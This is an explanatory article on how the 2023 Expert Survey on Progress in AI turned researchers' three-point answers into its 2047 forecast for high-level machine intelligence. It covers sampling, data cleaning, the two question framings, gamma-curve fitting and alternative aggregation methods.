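# How the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI turned researchers' answers into its 2047 forecast

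## What the survey asked and where the 2047 figure comes from

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, carried out the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI in October 2023. It asked 2,778 artificial intelligence researchers when machines will reach various abilities and what might follow if they do. The most quoted result is that the researchers, taken together, gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the previous survey, a year earlier, that date was 2060.

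The 2047 forecast is the year in which the average of some 1,700 curves crosses 50%. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI made each curve from one person's three answers. No participant was asked what the group believed, and about half of those who got the relevant question never named a year. They gave probabilities for three dates fixed by the questionnaire.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the survey in full. It appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

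### Who answered

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, her team tried to reach everyone who had published the year before in any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 of those addresses failed, leaving 18,459 people. Of these, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question, and 95% of those who did finished the survey. The team offered $50 or an equivalent reward because a pilot had shown that payment raised participation. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would be less likely to decide whether to take part based on those views.

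Because 85% of the invited researchers did not respond, the sample could still be unrepresentative. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. People from Asia took part at 84% of the general rate, which matters more for the forecast date because respondents who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia expected human-level machines about 11 years sooner than the rest. This evidence suggests that a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier year. The comparison covers only traits that can be looked up, so it can't show whether respondents and non-respondents had different private expectations. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the timing question before, which is somewhat reassuring.

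The 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey added four more venues. Inviting different people did not cause the 13-year drop from 2060 to 2047, because the 50% dates from respondents at the two original venues and the four new ones differed by about a quarter of a year.

### The event and its conditions

The 2047 figure comes from one question, about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Under the survey's definition, HLMI is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

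This is a higher bar than the one in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which required only a machine that could carry out most human professions about as well as a typical person. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) started from that definition and deliberately made it stricter. They noted that, other things being equal, surveys with a looser definition should yield earlier dates.

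The question includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI counts as having arrived once machines could do the work, even if no employer has yet bought them. It also assumes that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A respondent who saw a serious chance of a war or a collapse that would stop research was supposed to set that chance aside. The forecast is therefore conditional on this assumption, and without it the same researchers' forecast would presumably be later.

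Other respondents got a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date for FAOL was 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI, even though the two ideas sound similar. The HLMI forecast uses 1,714 sets of answers, from about 62% of respondents, mainly because the survey randomly split people between the two questions.

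### Three answers as three points on a curve

Someone who is unsure when an event will happen can express the uncertainty as a cumulative distribution function (CDF), a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. If *T* is the number of years until HLMI, the curve is

F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

the probability that the wait is no longer than *t* years. It can rise or stay flat as *t* grows but can never fall, since whatever has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. It approaches 1 only if the person is certain that HLMI will come eventually.

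One can also read the curve from a probability to a time. The 10th percentile is the time at which the curve reaches 10%, and the 90th percentile is the time at which it reaches 90%. The 50th percentile is called the median, and the person thinks the event is as likely to come before that time as after it. Survey researchers also use "median" to mean the middle answer when everybody's answers are sorted by size. The year 2047 is the median of the averaged curve, not the middle respondent's answer.

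A hypothetical respondent might expect a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, a 50% chance within 15 and a 90% chance within 40. Each answer gives one point on that person's CDF: (5, 0.1), (15, 0.5) and (40, 0.9). Counting from 2023, the curve passes through 10% in 2028, 50% in 2038 and 90% in 2063. The probability at 25 years could be anything from 50% to 90%, so an analyst who wants the whole curve has to fill in the stretches between the points. Grace (2022) published a plot of such curves from the previous survey and labelled them "attempted reconstructions" of people's probabilities.

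### Two ways of asking

The survey collected these pairs in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated the number of years until each would be reached. In the fixed-years framing, they estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022), which the 2023 version follows almost word for word, has respondents type three numbers in either framing.

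The survey software randomly assigned people to a framing in a 1:1 ratio. Each person kept the same framing for every timing question to reduce confusion, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains.

The framing should make no difference to someone with a settled CDF in mind, because both sets of questions ask for points on the same curve. Grace and colleagues made this argument in 2018 but reported that their respondents' answers did differ by framing. In 2023, too, the fixed-years framing gave later dates, with a 50% chance of HLMI after 34 years, compared with 17 under the other framing. The authors kept both framings because earlier research didn't clearly show which one produces more accurate predictions.

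The framings also differ in whether every respondent states a 50% date. Everyone in the fixed-probabilities group does, but a respondent in the fixed-years group might give HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 45% within 40. That probability is still below 50% in 2063, the last date on the form, so this person's 50% date can only be estimated by extrapolating beyond their answers.

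The 40-year horizon in the HLMI question began as a mistake. For the other milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, the fixed-years questions used 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote that the error dates from an earlier survey and that they kept the 40 so that results would stay comparable. (The 2018 paper gives the horizons as 10, 25 and 50 years, which fits neither version.) The answers are still valid, since a probability at 40 years is as good a point on a CDF as one at 50. But the fixed-years group gave no direct estimates for the decade after 2063, so the fitted curves have to extrapolate across it.

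### From the answers to the date

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the project's results page, uses the term "aggregate forecast" for the curve that combines all respondents' answers from both framings. Producing this curve and reading a date from it takes four steps.

1. Clean the answers. The authors removed sets that could not describe a CDF, such as probabilities that fall as time passes, along with incomplete ones. They also repaired some obvious slips: a respondent who typed "2033" when asked for a number of years evidently meant 10.
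2. Fit a curve to each person. For every remaining set of three points, they found the member of a standard family of curves, the gamma distributions, that comes closest to the points.
3. Average the curves. At each future year they took the mean of all the fitted probabilities, with every respondent counting equally.
4. Read off the dates. The average curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

The second and third steps leave the most room for choice. A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, does both differently. It fits flexible curves that can pass exactly through each person's answers, and it uses the median instead of the mean. Its author still thought the mean "a reasonable option" and was unsure which method suited the case best.

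### Where the method came from

The 2023 procedure goes back to the first survey, which ran from May to June 2016 and drew 352 responses from 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences. The main figure in the 2018 paper shows individual curves in grey with the combined forecast running through them, and its caption describes the method. Each respondent gave three data points, and "these were fit to the Gamma CDF by least squares". Least squares, the usual way of defining the closest fit, chooses the curve with the smallest sum of squared gaps between curve and data. The caption then defines the aggregate forecast as "the mean distribution over all individual CDFs", also called the "mixture" distribution.

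Grace and colleagues repeat the method in a statistical appendix, where they say they computed the reported medians and other quantiles from this summary distribution. Taking the headline year from the combined curve therefore also dates from the first survey. They don't explain in the appendix why they chose the gamma family over other curves, or why they averaged the curves rather than combining them another way. In the paper's discussion, they make only the general point that aggregated predictions can do much better than those of a randomly chosen individual.

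AI Impacts used the recipe again in 2022, when AI Impacts described the headline figure as the 50th percentile of an "equal mixture" of gamma distributions, one for each person. The three surveys gave these results for HLMI:

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI answers | 10% date | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 259 (before cleaning) | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 461 | 2029 | 2060 |
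| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |

The question and the main steps of the calculation did not change between 2022 and 2023, so the fall from 2060 to 2047 should reflect a change in what researchers said. The fixed-probabilities group gave its 50% dates directly, so this can be checked without fitting curves. Grace and colleagues averaged those dates for each year, discarding the most extreme values, and found that the expected wait had shortened by 12.5 years, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4. The drop is therefore better supported than the year 2047 itself. A different way of fitting or averaging could shift the 2022 and 2023 dates together and preserve much of the gap between them.

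## Preparing the answers

Respondents typed their answers into blank fields, and Grace and colleagues had to remove or repair some of them before fitting any curves. AI Impacts had published the main rules for these edits in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), before the 2023 survey began, and said they were meant to preserve what respondents had meant. Grace and colleagues also preregistered the 2023 survey and its analysis, filing a plan for both in advance. They are therefore unlikely to have picked the rules to reach a particular date.

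### Answers the authors removed

The counts in the journal paper's appendix cover every milestone question in the survey: the 39 tasks, the occupations, FAOL and HLMI. Each person answered six or seven on average. An "answer" in the table is a set of three year-probability pairs.

| Reason for removal | 2023 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities fall as time passes | 555 answers (206 people) | 92 answers (38 people) |
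| Probabilities sum to 100, from someone who gave falling ones elsewhere | 117 answers (67 people) | 27 answers (16 people) |
| No numeric probability | 21 answers | 6 answers |
| No numeric year | 95 answers | 15 answers |
| Incomplete | 568 answers (185 people) | 79 answers (36 people) |
| All answers checked | 17,793 (2,752 people) | 5,218 (711 people) |

If no answer appears under two headings, the 2023 survey removed 1,356 answers, or 7.6% of the total, compared with 4.2% in 2022. At the 2023 rate, it would have removed about 140 HLMI answers to leave the 1,714 it used. This estimate is rough because some questions probably confused people more than others.

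The first rule requires that a CDF never fall. A respondent in the fixed-years framing breaks it by giving a 50% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 20% within 40. In the fixed-probabilities framing, an example is answering 30 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance.

The second rule removes sets of answers that sum to 100 when the same person gave falling probabilities on another question. A likely cause of falling probabilities is that the person read the three blanks as separate periods and divided 100% among them. On that reading, 50, 30 and 20 means a 50% chance in the first decade, 30% in the second and 20% in the two decades after that, so the correct entries would have been 50, 80 and 100. The same misreading can also produce rising numbers, which look correct. If this person expects another milestone to take longer, they might enter 20, 30 and 50 when they should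 have entered 20, 50 and 100. AI Impacts wrote of the 2022 data that such answers suggest "the continuation of the same misunderstanding".

Someone who misread every question but never entered falling numbers would pass both checks. So would someone who understood the question and believed the cumulative probabilities were 10%, 30% and 60%, which is why a sum of 100 was not enough by itself to remove an answer. Any misread answers that remain make the forecast later, because the probability for one period is never larger than the cumulative probability up to its end.

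The first rule may push in the same direction. Among people who misread the blanks as separate periods, those who expect an early arrival put the most probability in the first period, so they are the most likely to enter falling numbers and have their answers removed. The effect on the HLMI date should still be small. If falling probabilities were as common for HLMI as across all milestones, the rule removed about 60 sets of HLMI answers. Even if every one of those people really gave a 90% chance by 2047, putting them back would raise the average probability for that year from 50% to a little over 51%.

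The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI also excluded incomplete answers, even though two points would still put some limits on a person's curve. The 568 incomplete answers came from only 185 people, about three each, so the gaps were mostly left by people who did so repeatedly.

### Answers the authors repaired

Many entries needed only light editing. The survey team changed "10%" to 10 and "<20" to 20, the top of the range the respondent gave. They removed other non-numeric entries unless the meaning was unambiguous.

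Some respondents entered a calendar year instead of a number of years. Taken literally, an entry of 2033 would turn a ten-year forecast into a wait of 2,033 years, putting HLMI in the year 4056. The analysis therefore treated any number between 2000 and 3000 as a calendar year and subtracted 2023, or 2022 for the earlier survey. The rule would change a genuine answer of 2,500 years to 477, but this hardly matters for a forecast of the next few decades, since either number puts the event far beyond 2047.

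### Small inconsistencies in the counts

The appendix describes the cleaning a second time, with numbers that don't match the first, longer list. In the second version, 196 people gave falling probabilities instead of 206, and only 7 of them gave sets that sum to 100, instead of 67. The lower figures were already in the January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues, while the longer list was new in the journal version. The older paragraph may have stayed in the paper after a recount. The next paragraph of the appendix applies the calendar-year correction to "fixed-years questions", where the answers are probabilities, but its opening sentence makes clear that this should read "fixed-probabilities questions".

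The HLMI sample has a smaller mismatch. The paper reports 1,714 answers in most places, but its comparison of the two framings has 875 in the fixed-probabilities group and 837 in the fixed-years group, a total of 1,712.

None of this could move the forecast much. Each respondent's probability for a given year lies between 0 and 1 and counts equally in the average, so two sets of answers out of 1,714 can change the result for any year by at most about 0.1 percentage points, and ten sets by about 0.6 points. The 50% date from the 2022 survey also changed by only one year, from 2059 when AI Impacts first reported it to 2060 in the preprint. Grace and colleagues attribute that change to small edits to the code and better data cleaning.

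The mismatches make it harder to retrace the cleaning from the paper alone. Tom Adamczewski, who wrote the 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, found that the earlier analysis relied on code notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. Adamczewski wrote new code and released it with the data in tadamcz's public repository, *espai*.

### What to do with "never"

Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" when asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability. This can be a coherent answer. If a person thinks there is a 70% chance that HLMI will ever arrive, their CDF levels off at 70%, so it reaches 10% and 50% but never reaches 90%.

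Grace and colleagues kept the answers of "never" and replaced the word with 100,000,000 years, because curve fitting requires a number and this one is beyond any period the forecast could cover. Deleting the answers would have removed some of the most sceptical people from the fixed-probabilities group but not from the fixed-years group, where sceptics could express the same view by entering 0%. The combined forecast would then have come out somewhat too early.

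The 2022 survey replaced "never" with the largest number of years that any other respondent gave, so the meaning of one person's answer depended on who else had taken part. If the longest wait anyone else entered was 1,000 years, "never" became 1,000 years, and a single entry of a million would have changed it to a million. A fixed value avoids this problem, though the choice of 100 million is still arbitrary.

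Grace and colleagues report that the analysis "was insensitive to the value of this upper bound". They don't explain why in that passage, but the claim is easy to believe. The aggregate forecast averages probabilities year by year, and a wait of one million years looks much the same as a wait of 100 million on a chart covering the next century. The answers also suggest that very few people wrote "never" about HLMI.

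### The HLMI answers before curve fitting

Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts summarises the HLMI answers as respondents gave them, before anyone fitted a curve. The 15th and 85th percentiles mark off the middle 70% of answers to each question. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the answers are numbers of years:

| Probability of HLMI | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
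| 10% | 2 years | 5 years | 20 years | 41.2 years |
| 50% | 7 years | 20 years | 50 years | 1,310 years |
| 90% | 15 years | 50 years | 100 years | about 457,000 years |

In the fixed-years framing, they are probabilities:

| Years from 2023 | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 10% | 50% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 4% | 30% | 75% | 34.7% |
| 40 | 10% | 50% | 95% | 54.6% |

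Each row summarises one question. The medians of 5, 20 and 50 years may come from three different people, so they don't describe the beliefs of a typical respondent.

The researchers disagreed widely. In the fixed-probabilities group, the middle 70% of answers for when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing ranged from 7 to 50 years away, or from 2030 to 2073. In the fixed-years group, the middle 70% of answers for the chance of HLMI by 2063 ranged from 10% to 95%. At least 15% of that group considered HLMI within ten years essentially impossible. The cleaning rules keep such answers because a CDF may stay at zero for a while. The median chance of HLMI within 20 years also differed between the two groups, at 50% in one and 30% in the other.

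### Why averaging the years fails

Averaging the years in each row would be the simplest way to combine the fixed-probabilities answers, but it would give a 10% chance of HLMI by 2064, a 50% chance by the year 3333 and a 90% chance within about 457,000 years. Half the group gave 50 years or less for the 90% question, and at least 85% gave 100 years or less.

The mean for 90% almost certainly comes from a handful of "never" answers. Neither the paper nor the reanalysis gives this explanation, but the arithmetic fits closely. With 875 people in the group, four answers recoded as 100 million years would contribute

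(4 × 100,000,000) / 875 ≈ 457,143 years

to the mean, which matches the published figure to three digits. A few enormous numbers typed by respondents could produce the same total, so this remains an inference.

If it is right, the mean reflects the number the analysts chose to replace "never" far more than the researchers' beliefs. If the analysts had used one million years, the same four answers would have added about 4,600 years to the mean, and if they had used 10,000 years, the answers would have added 46. The median would have stayed at 50 years in either case, because it depends only on how many answers lie above and below it.

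Leaving out the "never" answers would not solve the problem. The mean of the 50% answers is 1,310 years, 65 times the median. A single answer of 100 million years would have pushed that mean above 114,000, so the lower figure implies that nobody's answer to that question was converted to 100 million. One person entering a million years could account for most of the mean. Even in the 10% row, the mean is twice the 85th percentile. For FAOL, where the median answers were 40, 70 and 100 years, the means run from about 508,000 to just over a million years.

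A predicted wait can't be shorter than zero but has no upper limit, so one very long estimate can outweigh hundreds of others in a mean. For this reason, AI Impacts rejected averaging years to combine whole curves. Grace and colleagues did average the 50% dates when they compared the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but only after discarding the most extreme values.

Probabilities don't have this problem, because a sceptic can't answer below 0%. In the fixed-years group, the means of 18.3%, 34.7% and 54.6% are all within nine percentage points of the medians. Four people in a sample of 1,714 can't change the average probability for any year by even a quarter of a percentage point, whatever number stands in for "never".

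Averaging probabilities requires a probability from every respondent for the same year. The fixed-years group gave probabilities for 2033, 2043 and 2063. The fixed-probabilities group gave dates that differed from person to person, so the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI had to estimate the probability each person would have given for any other year.

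## Fitting a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers

An analyst doesn't need a curve to report how one group answered one question. Tom Adamczewski, in the reanalysis for AI Impacts, thinks the raw answers may even be preferable for that purpose, since they add no assumptions to what people typed. Curves become necessary when the answers refer to different points in time, as they do across the two framings. This also happens within the fixed-years framing, because respondents in 2022 gave probabilities for 2032, 2042 and 2062, and the 2023 survey used none of those years.

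Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. Joining the three points with straight lines would fill in the years between them but would give no estimate for the years after the last one. Fitting a curve to each expert's judgments and then combining the curves by formula is a standard approach. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), a review of ways to turn expert opinion into probabilities, lists it as one of two main ways to get a single distribution from several people. The other is to have the experts talk until they agree on one, which would be impractical with 1,714 respondents.

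### The gamma curve

A gamma distribution describes a quantity that can take any positive value, such as a waiting time. Two numbers determine it, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. Its CDF is

F(t; k, θ) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫ u^(k−1) e^(−u) du, with u running from 0 to t/θ,

where *t* is the number of years since the survey and Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve approach 1 as *t* grows.

The scale *θ* stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling it doubles the time it takes to reach any given probability. The shape *k* controls how the chance of the event happening in the next year, if it hasn't happened yet, changes over time. When *k* = 1, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−t/θ) and that chance stays the same. It starts at its highest and declines when *k* is below 1, and starts near zero and grows when *k* is above 1.

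When *k* is a whole number, the gamma distribution describes the wait for the *k*-th in a series of random events that come *θ* years apart on average. One could justify choosing it by supposing that HLMI requires a certain number of breakthroughs, though Grace and colleagues don't make that argument.

The fitted curve is the one whose *k* and *θ* minimise the sum of squared gaps

L = [p₁ − F(t₁)]² + [p₂ − F(t₂)]² + [p₃ − F(t₃)]²,

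where each *p* is a probability from the respondent's answers and each *t* is the matching number of years. The loss measures the gap in probability in both framings, even when the respondent supplied the years. A curve can therefore miss someone's 90% date by a century at little cost, provided that its probability at the stated date is close to 90%.

### A worked example

A respondent might give 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%, which are the median answers to the three HLMI questions. No simple formula gives the *k* and *θ* that best fit these answers, so a computer has to search for them.

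A reasonable first guess is *k* = 1.5. A gamma curve with that shape and a scale of 1 reaches 50% at *t* = 1.183, so reaching 50% at 20 years requires *θ* = 20 / 1.183, or about 16.9. The table compares this guess with the curve that has the smallest loss.

| | By 5 years | By 20 years | By 50 years | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 10% | 50% | 90% | |
| k = 1.5, θ = 16.9 | 10.2% | 50.0% | 88.4% | 0.00025 |
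| k = 1.59, θ = 15.6 | 9.5% | 50.4% | 89.5% | 0.00007 |

The first curve is almost exact at 5 and 20 years but 1.6 percentage points too low at 50. The second is slightly less accurate at 5 and 20 years but closer at 50, and none of its errors is much larger than half a point. The aggregate forecast uses the second curve's value at 24 years, a 59% chance of HLMI by 2047.

### Two parameters and three points

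Small gaps remain in that example because a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers. Since *θ* stretches all dates equally, the ratio between any two depends only on *k*. This respondent's 50% date is 4 times as far away as the 10% date, which requires a *k* of about 1.5. The 90% date is 2.5 times as far away as the 50% date, which requires a *k* of about 1.7, so the best fit has a *k* between these values.

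Other answers are much harder to fit with a single gamma curve. Suppose someone gives 10 years for 10%, 20 years for 50% and 150 years for 90%. This person thinks HLMI will probably come soon but could take very long if the current approach fails. A curve through the first two answers has a *k* of about 4.5, while one through the last two has a *k* well below 1. The next table shows two gamma curves that could represent this person's answers. Its last column uses a different measure of fit, which the next part explains.

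| | By 10 years | By 20 years | By 150 years | Sum of squared gaps | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 10% | 50% | 90% | | |
| k = 4.5, θ = 4.8 | 10% | 50% | almost 100% | 0.010 | 1.8 |
| k = 1, θ = 35 | 25% | 44% | 99% | 0.034 | 0.2 |

Least squares selects the first curve, which matches two of the respondent's answers but not the third. The curve reaches 90% after about 35 years, while the respondent's answer was 150 years.

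Adamczewski found that among the poor fits to the survey data plotted in the reanalysis, the gamma curve tends to match two points well and miss the third badly. The point it misses most is always the 10% or the 90% one. This happens because the loss squares the gap between the curve and each answer. A curve that has already reached 100% where the respondent said 90% is off by 0.1, which adds only 0.01 to the loss, however early it reached 100%. A curve that is still at zero where the respondent said 10% also adds only 0.01, but missing the 50% point can add up to 0.25.

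In one of the plotted cases, a respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. The curve's odds are about 7,000 to 1, which is 777 times the respondent's 9 to 1. In another case, where the fit is worse than about 84% of the others, the odds at the 10% point are off by a factor of 13. The median fit is acceptable, but Adamczewski estimates informally that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

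### Squared error and log loss

One of Adamczewski's two criticisms is that the loss function, squared error, treats a gap of 0.05 as equally serious anywhere on the curve. Moving from 99% to 94% is a much larger change of opinion than moving from 50% to 55%, because it cuts the odds from 99:1 to about 16:1, while the other move raises them from 1:1 to about 1.2:1.

The reanalysis recommends log loss instead, also called cross-entropy:

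L = −Σ [pᵢ ln F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − F(tᵢ))],

summed over the three answers. For each answer, this is smallest when the fitted probability equals the stated one. The amount by which it exceeds that minimum is the "excess" in the table above, and it is the same quantity as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

For a small gap *d*, the excess log loss is approximately d² / [2p(1 − p)]. The denominator shrinks as *p* approaches 0 or 1, so the same gap adds more log loss there. The excess is about 2d² at a stated probability of 50%, 5.6d² at 90% and 51d² at 99%. The difference can be even greater for larger gaps. The curve that turned 90% into 99.98% has a squared error of about 0.01 at that point, the same as a curve that turns 50% into 60%, but its excess log loss is about 0.56, compared with 0.02. If a curve reaches 100%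 where the respondent gave a lower probability, the log loss is infinite.

In the example with the 150-year answer, log loss therefore reverses the ranking, favouring the curve that is somewhat wrong at all three points over the one that badly misses the last. When Adamczewski refitted the survey's gamma curves with log loss, the extreme changes in odds disappeared, and most of the other curves hardly changed.

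People's stated probabilities may not be precise enough to deserve this much weight near the extremes. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* describes a small experiment in which people on a training course imagined driving a customer to Heathrow Airport. Some first gave a journey time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, and others first gave one they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average, so "95%" and "almost sure" may have meant much the same to them. A respondent who types 150 years next to "90%" might likewise mean only that HLMI is very likely by then. This makes the figure of 777 less alarming, but it doesn't justify a curve that reaches 90% more than a century earlier than the respondent said.

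### Why a gamma distribution?

Adamczewski also criticises the choice of the gamma family. The earlier analyses included no justification for it, and Adamczewski knows of no strong argument for any particular family here. Adamczewski accepts that an analyst may sometimes override an expert's answers for theoretical reasons. For example, if experts think of a quantity as the sum of many small independent contributions, a normal distribution could be appropriate even if their answers don't fit one exactly.

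The omission is common in this kind of work. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* looks at how health economists have used expert judgment, and reports that the studies that described their curves used standard families and either gave no reason for the choice or relied on general literature. There is also little evidence to guide the choice. For *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) searched for research on five aspects of elicitation, one of which was fitting standard curves to judgments and combining them. They found very little that supported or ruled out any specific method.

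One of the best-known protocols for eliciting experts' judgments is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed. Its software also uses least squares on the CDF, according to the SHELF manual page *Fit distributions to elicited probabilities*, so the survey's loss function is conventional. Unlike the survey, SHELF fits several families, including the normal, gamma and log-normal, and identifies the one with the smallest sum of squared gaps for each expert. The analyst can also give some answers more weight than others. Weighting each squared gap by 1 / [p(1 − p)] would bring the method close to log loss.

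Users of SHELF often ask for quartiles, the values at 25%, 50% and 75%. Squared error, the conventional loss function, differs less from log loss over that range than at 10% and 90%, so it suits quartiles better than the survey's questions.

An example in SHELF's introductory guide shows that the choice of distribution family can make little difference at an expert's three answers but a large difference in the tails. The expert gives a 25% chance that a candidate's vote share will be at most 25%, a 50% chance that it will be at most 30% and a 75% chance that it will be at most 40%. At those three vote shares, the fitted probabilities from ten families differ by no more than three percentage points. But the families' 5th percentiles range from a vote share of 2% to 20%, and their 95th percentiles from 49% to 64%.

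The same difficulty remains even if a curve passes through every answer. In *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, Gosling (2008) considers an expert whose quartiles match both a standard normal distribution and a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The chance that the quantity exceeds 3 is about 0.1% under the normal curve and about 7% under the Cauchy curve. Asking for the 10th and 90th percentiles as well is of limited help, because people can often judge probabilities only to the nearest 0.05. Gosling found that almost any symmetric curve with a single peak could still fit after allowing for that imprecision.

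Gosling advises testing whether the tails affect the result and showing experts what the fitted curve implies, so that they can revise their answers. SHELF's software produces this feedback, but the survey's respondents never saw their curves. If they had, a researcher who gave 150 years for a 90% chance could have objected to a curve that put the chance at nearly 100% by then.

### Curves that pass through all three answers

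Adamczewski's alternative is a set of "flexible distributions" that always match all three points. They use interpolation, which draws curves through given points, and the reanalysis describes the results as simple and smooth. The distributions can also match more than three points and can have an upper or lower limit.

Adamczewski developed the proprietary algorithm and offers it through a service called MakeDistribution, which charges for the programming interface that the analysis uses. The fitted curves for the survey are public, however, and the code repository includes a saved copy of every response from the service. Other researchers can check that the curves pass through the answers and average the curves again, but they can't see why the algorithm produced a particular path between two points.

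Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) identified two weaknesses in fitting a convenient family of curves to a few judgments. Doing so forces the expert's beliefs into the family's shape, and it ignores the many other distributions that would have fitted equally well. The flexible distributions remove the first problem but still assign one curve to each respondent, so the second remains. Oakley and O'Hagan's method addresses both by treating the shape of the expert's distribution as uncertain.

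An exact match isn't always desirable, either. *Characterising Uncertainty in Expert Assessments*, a paper on heavily skewed judgments, deliberately fits two parameters to three pieces of information to leave room for error in what the expert said, much as a straight line through scattered data leaves room for noise. A person who wrote 20 years could easily have written 18 or 25, so a curve that passes exactly through 20 may reproduce an accident. This is a good reason to accept the small gaps in the worked example, but a poor reason to accept the worst fits, in which the gamma curve misses an answer by a hundred years or more.

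### The effect on the aggregate forecast

Despite these differences, the choice of curve barely affects the combined result. Adamczewski recalculated the aggregate with gamma curves fitted by log loss and found hardly any change. Replacing the gamma with flexible distributions had only slightly more effect. Adamczewski also tried the Weibull distribution, a two-parameter family often used for the lifetimes of machines, and the generalised gamma, which has a third parameter and includes both the gamma and the Weibull as special cases. Both made little difference, whether fitted by squared error or by log loss. Even the generalised gamma apparently can't match every set of three answers, though Adamczewski has no proof of this.

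Adamczewski suggests the effect is small because most of the fits were acceptable, but admits to not fully understanding why, since some of the errors are clearly biased in one direction.

The first is that the aggregate forecast averages probabilities, not odds. The 777-fold error in odds is an error of just under 10 percentage points in probability, from one respondent among 1,714. If 15% of the curves were too high by 10 points in the same year, the average for that year would be too high by 1.5 points. Squared error poorly measures how well a curve represents someone's opinion near the extremes, but minimizing it limits errors in probability, which matter most when the next step is to average probabilities.

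The second is that 2047 lies 24 years after the survey, in a period that the answers cover fairly well. People in the fixed-years group gave probabilities for 20 and 40 years, so any curve that passes through their answers must lie between those two probabilities at 24 years. Their raw answers averaged 34.7% and 54.6%, and a straight line between those averages crosses 50% after about 35 years. The published figure for this group, which relies on gamma curves, is 34 years. The gamma assumption therefore moves this group's 50% date by only about a year compared with a straight line.

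In the fixed-probabilities group, each person chose their own dates, so 24 years can fall before, between or after them. If it falls before someone's 10% date, the probability must be below 10%, and if it falls after their 90% date, the probability must be above 90%. The choice of curve matters little in either case. It can matter more when 24 years falls between two answers. For the respondent who answered 5, 20 and 50 years, a curve could in principle give anything from 50% to 90% by 2047. In practice, smooth curves give similar values. Least-squares fits give 58% with a Weibull distribution, 59% with a gamma and 61% with a log-normal, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a normal distribution.

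Other dates on the HLMI curve have less support from the answers. The 10% date, 2027, is four years after the survey, and the fixed-years group gave no probability for any time before 2033. Its average for 2027 could therefore be anywhere from zero to 18.3%, its average for 2033. The fixed-probabilities group was asked for a 10% date directly, which limits how far the choice of curve can move the combined 10% date. The 80% date, 2110, is 47 years after the last date on the fixed-years form.

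### Beyond the last answer

The 50% date for FAOL, 2116, is 93 years after the survey, but the fixed-years version of the question only went out to 50 years. For the half of the sample who got that version, reaching 2116 means extrapolating the fitted curves more than four decades past the last horizon in the question.

The fixed-years group gave an average probability of 24.7% at 50 years. Its answers are therefore consistent with any average from 24.7% to 100% by 2116, and the assumed shape of the curve determines the figure within that range. The fixed-probabilities group's answers are more informative about 2116, because its median answers for FAOL were 40, 70 and 100 years, and 2116 is 93 years after the survey, between the last two.

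A respondent who gave the median answer to each of the fixed-years questions would have put the chance of FAOL at 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Three common families can match the last two answers almost exactly while giving about half a percent at 10 years:

| Family | By 20 years | By 50 years | By 2116 | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 2% | 10% | 28% | 2165 |
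| Gamma | 2% | 10% | 26% | 2181 |
| Log-normal | 2% | 10% | 22% | 2252 |

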